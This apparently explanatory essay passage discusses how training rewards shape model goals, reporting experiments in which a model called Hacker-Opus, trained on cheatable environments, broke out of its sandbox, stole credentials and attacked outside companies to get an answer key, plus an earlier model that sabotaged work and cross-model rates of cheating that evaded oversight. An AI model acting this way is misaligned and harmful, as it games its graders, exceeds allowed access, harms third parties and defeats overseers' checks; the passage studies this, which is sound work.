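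The same rewards produced very different behaviour under different instructions, so a score does not determine what a network trained by gradient descent comes to aim at. This supports Hubinger's argument, and the comparison with evolution could not have settled it. But a short change to the instructions prevented most of the harm. Natural selection could not instruct our ancestors in how to interpret sugar, so this result also supports those who say that trainers have means of control that evolution lacked.

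Anthropic has since trained a larger model, called Hacker-Opus, on 80 of its own training environments that it knew could be cheated. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key, even after describing the targets as real. The version before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus's written reasoning was strongly focused on satisfying whatever was grading it. When there was no clear grader, it behaved well, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

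People evolved to want things that used to accompany reproductive success, such as sugar and sex. The comparison with evolution would have suggested that a model would similarly pursue things that accompanied a high score in training. Hacker-Opus instead seems to have acquired the score itself as a goal, more like an animal that deliberately maximises its number of offspring. The 2025 model differed from both, since it sabotaged work when no reward was on offer. Gradient descent can evidently produce several kinds of unwanted goal, depending on the details of training.

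Models also differ widely in how readily they cheat. In a set of artificial tasks where cheating required serious harm and evading oversight, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini cheated more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 did so less than 10% of the time, although some models may have recognised that they were being tested. If optimisation inevitably produced bad goals, models trained by broadly similar methods would be unlikely to differ this much.

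Both of Anthropic's experiments used environments chosen for their flaws, so neither shows how often ordinary training leads to such behaviour. They are more informative about whether developers would notice it. The researchers who trained Hacker-Opus found it very hard to tell from standard behavioural tests that anything was wrong.
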